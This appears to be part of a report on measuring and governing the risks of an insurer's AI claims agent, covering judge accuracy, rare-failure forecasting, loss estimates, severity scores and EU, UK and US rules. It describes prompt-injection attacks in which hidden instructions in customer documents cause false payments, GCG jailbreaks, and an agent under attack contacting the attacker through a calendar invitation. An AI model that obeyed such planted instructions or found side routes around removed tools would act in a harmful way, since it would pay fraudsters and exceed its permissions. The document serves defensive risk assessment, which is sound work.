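Suppose the judge marks 5% of the agent's decisions as wrong, with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.02. The true error rate is (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ (0.9 − 0.02), or about 3.4%. In 10,000 decisions, the agent made about 341 mistakes. The judge caught about 307 of them and also marked about 193 correct decisions as wrong. A small false positive rate has a large effect because the agent makes far more correct decisions than wrong ones.

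The correction is only as reliable as the two rates in it. If the handlers estimated the FPR from 200 correct decisions and the judge objected to four of them, the 95% interval for the FPR is 0.8% to 5.0%. The agent's true error rate could then be anywhere from about zero to 4.7%, even ignoring the other sources of uncertainty. If the judge objected to 40 of 2,000 correct decisions instead, that range would be 2.6% to 4.0%. Handlers could also review all 500 decisions that the judge marked as wrong, which would remove the false alarms, and a random sample of the rest, which would give an estimate of the missed mistakes.

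A judge may also make different kinds of mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge's mistakes differ between the two, it reports failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. In practice, earlier researchers found that their judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. A judge's mistakes can also vary with the attack. Some attacks add strings of nonsense characters that may make the model ramble, and judges sometimes count the rambling as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

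### What eight judges made of the same answers

Judges also disagree because researchers haven't told them what to look for. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

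The researchers then had eight judges from these papers grade the same answers. To get the answers, they used the GCG attack to send 520 harmful requests to each of two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found that the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The eight judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 answers, nearly all of them clear failures of the attack. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher had labelled as successes.

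Their paper gives the errors of four of the judges, from which the overall rates follow:

| Judge | Successes it missed, out of 48 | Other answers it counted, out of 992 | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |
| Human label | – | – | 4.6% |

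OpenAI Moderation identified just 13 of the 48 successes, but its false alarms happened to offset its misses, so its rate is only one percentage point above the human's. Testers who compare only the totals would think it a fairly good judge.

The choice of judge could also reverse which model appeared more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier found Llama-2 more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama-3, although the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI Moderation found Llama-3 more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5% for Llama-2. OpenAI Moderation had flagged 32 answers in which Llama-3 appeared to refuse, mostly after requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier had missed 14 successful requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

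Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. Asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story in which pirates demanded a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as a joke. Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what the attacker asked from whether its answer could hurt anyone, and the judges weighted these differently. The failure rate also depended on the pass mark. With one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 was enough but 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

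The human labels came from one person, so they are a point of reference and may contain mistakes. The models and the main judge model are also old. But any test involves the same choices about what counts as a failure. In the insurer's scope, a test with hidden instructions counts as a failure only if a payment is actually made.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A confidence interval uses only the number of failures, so when a test finds none, it can give only an upper limit on the failure rate. Testers can learn more by measuring how close each input came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. Two emails may both fail to fool the agent in a test, but one might work once in ten thousand attempts and the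 other once in a billion.

The researchers convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extending the line gives the score they would expect from the worst query in a much larger set. They have some theoretical reason to expect a line, because extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, shows that the upper ends of many different distributions take this form.

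Suppose the testers send 1,000 hostile emails and none works. The tenth most dangerous has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of working, and the most dangerous has a 1 in 10,000 chance. In powers of ten, the probability rises from 10⁻⁶ for the worst 1% of emails to 10⁻⁴ for the worst 0.1%, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If the trend is a straight line on this scale, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in emails. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 emails is about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%. For the worst of 100,000 it is about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, so a fraudster who found that email and sent it repeatedly would succeed about once in every 60 attempts.

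Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The table gives the average error for three quantities across a wider range of sample sizes. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

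| Quantity | What it means | Error of the line | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among all the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

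An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been far off. The line underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled many answers and looked for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues later estimated the chance of any harmful answer, using importance sampling to reduce the computation needed. From estimates for 30% of their queries, they accurately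 predicted the worst-case risk for the other 70%. However, they were extrapolating to a set little more than twice as large, while Jones and colleagues' main tests of worst-query risk extrapolated to sets 10 to 900 times as large.

### When the forecast fails

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may start using it in new ways, but they did not test either situation.

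Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested eleven language models on real user messages that a dataset had marked as toxic, and measured the chance that each reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models, which is a serious weakness. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

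The forecast depends on two assumptions that can fail. The first is that the scores continue along a straight line. If they don't, the forecast may be too high or too low. The second is that the test includes any rare kind of query that is especially dangerous. If one is missing, the forecast will tend to be too low. Suppose one hostile email in 5,000 uses a trick that the testers haven't thought of. A test of 1,000 emails would have an 82% chance of containing no example, in which case the line would describe only the ordinary tricks, and no calculation based on those emails could reveal the rare one. Among 100,000 real attacks, about 20 would use it.

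Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model so that the forecast from the test set matches the worst results in the simulated deployment. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a password-guarding game and about 14 in a maze with traps. They trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. An insurer that rents its model usually couldn't retrain it, and the training also requires examples of the rare queries.

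In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate small probabilities in stages, without relying on a straight line. They start with random prompts and keep the most harmful, say the worst tenth. They make small changes to those to get new prompts, keep the worst tenth again, and continue until enough prompts cross a chosen threshold. If that takes three rounds and 30% of the final prompts cross the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. They used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique and suggests using its estimates as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

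The staged method needs an exact definition of "random prompts", and Eshra and colleagues defined theirs mathematically, using another language model's representations of words. The resulting probabilities can be used to compare models fairly, but the researchers warn against treating them as failure rates in real use. Their estimates changed substantially when they used a different model to generate the prompts.

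After the launch, the insurer can make its forecast reflect real conditions more closely. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among the queries that arrive and updating the forecast as more come in. If the most dangerous email in March had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a false payment and April's had a 1 in 100 chance, the insurer could act before losing any money.

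## How do results reach the people who own the risk?

The improved agent got 3% of storm claims wrong in the test, and its true error rate is probably between 1.9% and 4.7%. The 3% limit came from an acceptable loss of £90,000 a year, so the head of claims needs the test result as a yearly loss, along with how uncertain that loss is.

### From a failure rate to a loss

A mistake may do no harm if somebody catches it in time. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, therefore splits the expected loss on a single case into three parts:

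expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × average severity

The middle term is the chance that a failure causes harm despite the safeguards. Multiplying the expected loss per case by the number of cases in a year gives the annual exposure.

If nothing catches the agent's mistakes, the middle term is 1. With 10,000 storm claims a year and an average loss of £300 per mistake, the exposure is £90,000 at the measured rate, with an interval of £57,000 to £141,000. The agent's mistakes may therefore cost much less than the limit or exceed it by more than 50%.

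Suppose the insurer considers having a clerk approve every storm payment. To estimate how many mistakes the clerk would catch, the testers mix 50 wrong decisions in with ordinary ones, and the clerk catches 20. That would cut the exposure by 40%, to between £34,000 and £85,000, which is within the limit. But because 50 planted mistakes are a small sample, the 95% interval for the share caught is wide, from 28% to 54%. If both rates are at their worst, the loss is still about £102,000.

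Srivastava would credit a safeguard only if a test has shown that it works under realistic failure. Human reviewers also need enough information, time, competence, authority and independence to overrule the system. A clerk who catches 40% of mistakes on a quiet day may catch far fewer during a flood, so the testers should plant the mistakes in a simulated storm week.

The agent's loss also needs to be compared with what staff errors would cost on the same claims. If staff would get 1% of them wrong, their errors would cost about £30,000 a year, and the agent's additional cost would be £27,000 to £111,000.

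Some of the harm falls on customers. If a third of the agent's mistakes are wrong refusals, between 63 and 157 customers a year will not receive money they are owed. Srivastava advises against putting a price on non-financial harm and adding it to the financial losses. The insurer could instead report how many customers it expects to wait more than a month for a valid payment. Error rates do not include any harm the agent causes without making a mistake, for example by correctly applying a policy exclusion that few customers understood.

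### When one model repeats the same mistake

If a single model misapplies a rule, it will repeat the error on every claim where the rule matters, whereas a hundred claims handlers would each make different mistakes.

Two agents might each get 3% of storm claims wrong on average over many years. The first has the same error rate every year. The second misreads the policy's rule on seawater, so it gets 1% wrong in most years but 21% in the one year in ten when the sea floods a town. On 10,000 claims a year, each agent's errors cost £90,000 on average, but the second agent's cost £30,000 in most years and £630,000 in a flood year.

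The number of storm claims varies as well, so the insurer can simulate many years and look at the whole range of losses. For each simulated year, a program does the following:

1. It draws a number of claims, which is 5,000 in 40% of years, 10,000 in 50% and 30,000 in 10%.
2. It draws the agent's error rate for that year.
3. It multiplies the two, then multiplies the result by £300 and records the loss.

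After thousands of simulated years, the losses would look roughly like this:

| | Agent with a steady error rate | Agent that misreads the seawater rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | £90,000 | £90,000 |
| Loss in the middle (median) year | £90,000 | £30,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years | £270,000 | £882,000 |
| Largest loss | £270,000 | £1,890,000 |

This simulation draws sea floods and the number of claims separately, but the stormiest years probably bring the worst sea floods. If every sea flood fell in a year with 30,000 claims, the second agent's average loss would rise to £210,000, even though the average number of claims and the average yearly error rate would stay the same.

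Srivastava distinguishes expected, stressed and tail loss. For the second agent in the table, the expected loss is £90,000. A stressed loss is the loss in a chosen scenario, such as £630,000 for a sea flood in a year with 10,000 claims. A tail loss describes losses in the worst years, which average £882,000. An insurer that knew only the expected loss might set aside far too little money.

Testers can easily miss this kind of error. If they took claims from three storms in different years, there would be a 73% chance that none of those years had a sea flood. In that case, they would report an error rate of about 1% for the second agent, a third of its true average.

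The insurer can limit the damage without knowing which rule the agent will misread. Staff could review one storm claim in 20 on the day it arrives, and stop the agent if they find three mistakes in any batch of 20 reviewed claims. If the agent were getting 21% of claims wrong, they would have an 82% chance of stopping it within 400 claims and a 97% chance within 800. The insurer would have lost about £50,000 after 800 claims. If the error rate were 3%, staff would stop the agent unnecessarily about once every two years. These estimates assume that staff recognise the mistakes and keep up with the reviews. If 3,000 claims arrived before they finished the first batch, the loss could reach £189,000.

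### Losses from attacks that nobody can predict

Annual fraud losses are much harder to estimate because attacks have no natural frequency, so last year's count of hostile emails may be a poor guide to next year's.

Insurers can't yet rely on records from elsewhere to estimate how often AI agents will cause claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses data on cyber losses, software failures and AI incidents to estimate how severe losses from agents could be, but does not treat the data as direct evidence of how often agents will cause insurance claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) likewise says the insurance industry still has to develop frequency tables for AI failures.

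The objection is correct about the number of attacks, but testers can still measure how often an attack works once someone tries it. Scenario analysis uses that success rate to calculate the loss if a particular attack happens, while people judge how likely the attack is. Bank stress tests work in much the same way.

Suppose the developers have reduced the agent's weakness to hidden instructions. The testers send the most successful wording 1,000 times, and the agent makes four false payments. The success rate is 0.4%, with a 95% interval of about 0.16% to 1.0%. The insurer can then calculate the loss in several scenarios:

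| If this happens | False payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One fraudster sends 1,000 emails | 4 | £2,000, or about £5,000 at the top of the interval |
| The wording spreads and 50 fraudsters send 1,000 emails each | 200 | £100,000, or about £256,000 at the top of the interval |
| A fraudster finds a wording that works half the time and sends it 1,000 times | 500 | £250,000 |
| One fraudster sends 1,000 emails and the £500 limit fails, so each payment is £50,000 | 4 | £200,000 |

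The head of claims still has to judge how likely each scenario is, but a rough estimate is often enough. If a safeguard costs £20,000 a year and would prevent the £250,000 loss, it pays for itself when the chance of that loss is above 8% a year. The fraud team may not know whether the chance is 15% or 30%, but either would justify the safeguard.

People can dismiss a large loss in a scenario because it comes without a probability, or spend too much on a dramatic scenario that will probably never happen. Testers may also consider each danger separately and miss how they combine. *CROs urged to use 'creative' stress tests for interconnected risks* (Lai, 2026) reports that chief risk officers were recently urged to test for such combinations. The insurer could add a scenario in which fraudsters strike during a flood, when staff are behind on their reviews.

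*Underwriting the Agent Economy* goes too far in arguing that red teaming sets an upper bound on severity by showing how badly a system can fail. Testers show only the worst failure they managed to cause, and a better attacker might cause a worse one. A limit in ordinary software gives a firmer bound. If the payment service releases no more than £20,000 a day without approval, and the insurer discovers every fraud within three days, a fraud through that service can't cost more than £60,000.

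### Severity scores for software and for agents

Security teams often report a severity score instead of a sum of money. These scores most commonly come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or more are critical. The base score reflects how an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much doing so could harm the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

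The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The database supplies only base scores, and users have to account for current threats and their own defences. CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains that a base score describes a reasonable worst case in a system without safeguards. Unless users add information about threats, scores are calculated as if attackers have a working exploit, although only 3% to 5% of publicly catalogued flaws have a known one. In one example, a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device scores 9.3. The score falls to 8.7 behind a firewall, and to 7.7 if the organisation also has a system that recognises and blocks the attack.

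Scores can also differ because organisations interpret the criteria differently, as *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out. CVSS would suit the website flaw that lets one customer read another's claim. But it doesn't measure how often a hidden instruction fools the agent, and it doesn't cover storm mistakes, because they involve no attacker.

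OWASP, the wider organisation to which the AI Exchange belongs, has developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March. It starts with the CVSS score and adds an amount that depends on what the agent can do:

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

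The ten factors are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, variability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents and self-modification. Each scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

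Suppose the weakness to hidden instructions has a CVSS score of 5.3. The claims agent might score 1 each for autonomy and language, 0.5 each for tools, context, variability, opacity and memory, and 0 for the rest, for a total of 4.5. The uplift is 4.7 × 0.45 × 0.97 ≈ 2.05. Without effective safeguards, the AIVSS score is 7.4, which is high. With partial safeguards, it is 6.1, which is medium.

The uplift helps in choosing a repair. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1 but an AIVSS score of 7.1, because the assistant has a long memory and can alter its own goals. In such cases, OWASP recommends restricting what the agent can do, because patching the flaw alone would leave most of the risk.

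The size of the mitigation factor has less support. OWASP chose 0.67 by consensus as a provisional value and plans to adjust it when organisations report real results. At that value, even strong safeguards can lower a score by only a third, whereas in the earlier example, enforcing the £500 limit in the payment service would cut the average loss per fraudulent email from £1,000 to £10. OWASP's ten worked examples all assume weak or missing safeguards, and all are rated high or critical, although their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4.

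A reader also needs to know which version of AIVSS produced a score. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used version 0.5 to rate 48 threats to a payments protocol for AI agents. That version averaged the CVSS score and the agent's factors, so one threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 received an AIVSS score of 6.3. Version 0.8 would give the same threat at least 8.9 if there were no effective safeguards.

OWASP AI Exchange lists four factors for ranking the severity of flaws in agents: how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect persists between sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can reverse it. For the claims agent, a false payment may be hard to reverse, but it doesn't spread. The head of claims learns more about what could go wrong from these four judgements than from a score of 7.4, even though the score looks more precise.

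### What a single number hides

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) graded agents by the worst action they took under attack, on a scale from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6 (a series of increasingly harmful actions). An irreversible action that affects only the user is L3, one that affects someone else is L4, and one that gives an outsider access or other new powers is L5.

In one test, a defence removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email, and the benchmark's attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%. But in one run, the agent still contacted the attacker by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark missed this because it checked only for an email. Another defence, which marked untrusted text, lowered the success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three.

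Those counts are too small to prove that the second defence made severe attacks more common. They also come from GPT-4o mini, an older model. The three newer models in the main comparison took no harmful actions even without a defence. Still, an organisation that compared only success rates would have missed both problems. Severity grades need checking too. Three AI judges matched a rule-based grader on 86% to 97% of runs, but all three graded every L6 run as only L4.

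The main ways of rating severity answer different needs:

| Method | What it rates | Result | Measures frequency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | A software flaw | A score from 0 to 10 | No |
| AIVSS 0.8 | A flaw and the powers of the agent that has it | A score from 0 to 10 | No |
| OWASP AI Exchange's factors | The harm an agent's failure could do | Four separate judgements | No |
| Owiredu-Ashley's scale | The worst action in a test run | A level from L0 to L6 | Yes, as the share of runs at each level |

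Scores can help people decide which flaws to examine first. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) places CVSS scores on diagrams of possible attacks and defences, then uses them to rank routes into a system and compare repairs. But OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores or reading the gap between two scores as a difference in financial loss. A score of 8 does not mean twice the loss of a score of 4. The insurer should therefore report the failure rate, the severity and the number of cases alongside any score.

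### Who receives the report, and what it contains

The head of claims needs the results first, because someone with authority over the agent has to answer for its mistakes, and a clerk who approves 500 payments a day can't take over that responsibility. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop.

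Independent validators, who neither built nor tested the agent, should receive the test claims, the agreed answers, the logs and the calculations so they can challenge the result. They should also repeat some of the work. The board needs much less detail. It could receive the range of losses, the limit, the worst scenarios, and the name of the person who accepted them. OWASP makes the chief security officer responsible for explaining critical risks to the board, and recommends a separate committee to classify each agent's risk before release.

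The full report should contain:

- the scope, and any known differences between the tested copy and the live system
- the configuration, including the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and policy documents
- every failure rate, with its interval, the number of cases and the number of attempts
- evidence of how accurate the judge was
- the areas that nobody tested
- the residual risk, including losses, scenarios and harm to customers
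- an expiry date for the evidence
- the changes that would require a new test

Reports can easily leave out how reliable the judges were. Suppose the two senior handlers disagreed about 30 of the 600 storm claims before discussing them. Those disagreements outnumber the agent's 18 mistakes, so another pair of handlers might have reached a noticeably different error rate.

The expiry date and the list of changes stop people from basing new decisions on old evidence. Srivastava proposes recording which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change invalidates only the results it affects. If the insurer's app starts compressing photos more heavily, the testers must repeat the storm test but not the penetration tester's £501 request, which depends only on the payment service.

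There is little public evidence about how organisations report such results to their boards. Developers such as Anthropic publish attack success rates in system cards, but those rates can't include a customer's losses, which depend on how the customer uses the model. Srivastava illustrates *R-BED* with an invented refund agent and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions. The contents listed above are sensible but unproven precautions.

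### Accept, reduce, transfer or avoid

OWASP lists four ways to treat a risk: mitigate, transfer, accept or avoid it. The agent's measured rate equals the agreed limit, so the head of claims may accept the storm result or decide to do more than the rule requires.

To avoid the risk, the insurer could leave storm claims to staff. If each claim costs £12 in staff time, 10,000 claims cost £120,000, and staff mistakes add £30,000. The total of £150,000 is more than the agent's expected loss of £90,000. But staff would wrongly refuse fewer customers and be less likely to repeat one mistake thousands of times, so they could be the better choice despite costing more.

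Staff could reduce the risk by reviewing one storm claim in 20 the same day, which would cost about £6,000 a year. The reviews would barely change ordinary losses, because 95% of storm claims would go unchecked, but they would limit the damage from a repeated mistake.

The insurer could also transfer part of the loss, for example by buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or signing a contract that makes the model's supplier pay for some failures. Reinsurance can cover the insurer's losses, but it can't undo the wrong refusal of a customer's claim for a flooded kitchen.

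The insurer could also delay the decision and test more claims. If two handlers each spend £12 of time on a claim, another 2,400 test claims would cost about £58,000. If the error rate stayed at 3%, the interval would narrow to between 2.4% and 3.7%, or £73,000 to £110,000 a year. The insurer would have spent the equivalent of more than half its annual limit and still not know whether the agent meets that limit. In this case, limiting the damage is a better use of the money than measuring the same average more precisely.

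The head of claims therefore accepts the risk from ordinary storm claims for a limited time, provided the reviews take place. Staff will handle seawater claims until the testers have covered them. Srivastava also treats authorisation as a conditional decision that a named authority makes for a fixed period, and insists that unresolved questions never count as evidence of safety.

### The claims agent's entry in the risk register

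A risk register is the list in which an organisation records its main risks, who owns them and what it has decided to do. The insurer gives the agent one entry with two parts:

| | Storm claims | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The agent pays or refuses claims wrongly, possibly repeating one mistake many times | The agent pays invalid claims because of text in a customer's document |
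| Owner | Head of claims | Head of claims |
| Evidence | 600 claims from three storms, tested on the launch version | The most successful wording, sent 1,000 times to the launch version |
| Failure rate | 3.0% (1.9% to 4.7%) | 0.4% (0.16% to 1.0%) |
| Judge | Two senior handlers, who at first disagreed about 30 claims | Records of the dummy payment service |
| Expected loss | £57,000 to £141,000 a year | No annual figure, because the number of attacks is unknown |
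| Loss in a bad scenario | £630,000 if the agent gets 21% of 10,000 claims wrong and nobody stops it | £250,000 if a fraudster finds a wording that works half the time |
| Harm to customers | 63 to 157 wrong refusals a year | Delays for honest customers if the insurer suspends payments |
| Safeguards | Same-day review of one claim in 20, with power to stop the agent | A £500 limit per payment and a £20,000 daily limit without approval |
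| Not tested | Seawater damage and other languages | Retouched photos and other languages |
| Decision | Accept, but send seawater claims to staff | Accept while both payment limits work |
| Expires | 30 September, before the autumn storms | 31 March, because attack methods change quickly |
| Test again sooner if | The model, instructions, policy wording or photo processing changes | The model, instructions, filters or tools change, or staff find a successful attack |

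The residual risk from hidden instructions is small for a single fraudster but much larger if a more effective wording appears. The daily limit gives the insurer time to react. The penetration tester has to confirm that both limits work before the head of claims signs the entry. If the supplier releases a new model in February, both acceptances lapse until the testers have new results, even if the entry gives later expiry dates.

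## What do laws and supervisors require?

The head of claims chose the 3% limit on storm mistakes without needing a regulator's approval. Regulators tell many financial firms how often to run penetration tests and on which systems, but their newer rules on testing AI usually leave those choices to the organisation. Some of these newer rules are voluntary or have not yet taken effect.

### Penetration tests that firms have to run

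The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. All but the smallest must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Article 25 lists suitable tests, including vulnerability scans, source code reviews, scenario-based tests and penetration tests. Firms choose among them according to their risks.

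Authorities also require some firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. They select firms based on their importance to the financial system and their exposure to technology risk. Specialists first research which criminals or hostile states might realistically attack the firm. Testers then imitate those attackers' methods on live systems for at least 12 weeks, without telling the staff who defend the network. Afterwards, the firm must give the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs.

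If an insurer in the EU used an AI agent to settle claims, these testers could attack the agent along with the insurer's other systems. But once a hidden instruction had produced a payment, they would have little reason to send it another 999 times to measure how often it worked. Three years between tests is also a long time for an AI system. If the supplier released a new model every three months, the insurer could use about a dozen versions in that time.

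Organisations that handle card payments have a similar duty under contract rather than by law. The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires internal and external penetration tests at least once every 12 months and after any significant change to the systems. The organisation must fix exploitable weaknesses, then repeat the test to confirm that the fixes worked. An insurer that takes premiums by card can use the standard to schedule its penetration tests, but not to decide how many storm claims to test.

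DORA does not cover a purely British insurer. The Bank of England has its own scheme, CBEST, in which testers use intelligence about real attackers. Business Quarter reports that the Bank is updating CBEST as attackers become more capable. The Bank and the UK's financial regulators are also consulting on guidance on managing cyber risk until February 26, 2027. The guidance would explain how existing rules apply without adding new ones.

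### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. The category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance.

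The article covers much of what a stress test examines. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers must also protect them against attacks, including poisoned training data, tampering with ready-made components, adversarial inputs and attempts to extract confidential information.

Article 9 requires developers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into use, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The insurer's limit of 3% of storm claims is one such threshold. But the law gives no figures, so one lender might accept a 2% error rate in a credit model and another 6%, and each could argue that its threshold suited the purpose. Developers must at least keep test logs and signed, dated test reports, so a regulator could check whether someone changed the threshold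 after seeing the results.

European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the detail. A developer that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. One of the main reasons was that the standards were late.

| Duty | Who must comply | When |
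|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | The model's developer | Since August 2, 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission since August 2, 2026 |
| Testing and robustness for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring (Articles 9 and 15) | The provider of the system | From December 2, 2027 |
| Testing and robustness for high-risk AI in products that EU safety laws already cover (Articles 9 and 15) | The provider of the system | From August 2, 2028 |

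A provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. An insurer that built an agent around a rented model would usually be the agent's provider, while the model's supplier would be the model's provider.

Article 15 would probably not apply to the claims agent even if it worked in the EU, because settling household claims is not on the list of high-risk uses. Setting health insurance premiums is on the list, so the insurer would have to test the robustness of a model that did this, even if an employee approved every price. The list is based on the kind of decision a system makes and its effect on people's rights, not on the number of decisions or the money involved, so the agent is not high-risk just because it makes 200,000 payment decisions a year without approval. The insurer may still have to test the agent under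 DORA if the agent supports a critical or important function.

### The duty to attack the largest models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Developers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which they attack their own models to find and reduce systemic risks. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this group unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise.

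The Commission can now evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes the duty much firmer than most requirements to test AI, but the law doesn't specify how many attacks developers must try or what share may succeed.

The tests may also have little to do with the insurer's risks. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted to help developers comply, names four systemic risks that developers should always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. Fraudulent payments of £450 are not a systemic risk to the EU, so a supplier could meet its duties in full without ever testing whether an invoice can fool a claims agent.

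Companies that build on a model are entitled to documentation of its capabilities and limitations. But the details of the developer's adversarial testing go into a separate file for the authorities, so an insurer that wants them has to ask for them in its contract.

### American banks and the gap around agents

The main American guidance on testing banks' models does not cover AI agents. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued this guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), on April 17, 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped how banks checked their models since 2011. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

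SR 26-2 covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as a model that predicts which borrowers will default. Testing may include out-of-sample tests, also called held-out tests, and out-of-time tests, which use data from a different period. For an out-of-time test, a bank might build a default model on loans from 2022 to 2024 and test it on loans from 2025. Banks may also compare alternative assumptions and examine the quality of the data. Tests should be more rigorous for more complex and important models.

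Validation is a broader check of whether a model works as expected and where its limits lie. It generally takes place before the bank first uses the model, and has three components:

- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewers examine the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests.
- **Outcomes analysis:** they compare the model's outputs with what actually happened, for example a predicted default rate of 2% with an actual rate of 3%.
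- **Ongoing monitoring:** they check whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change.

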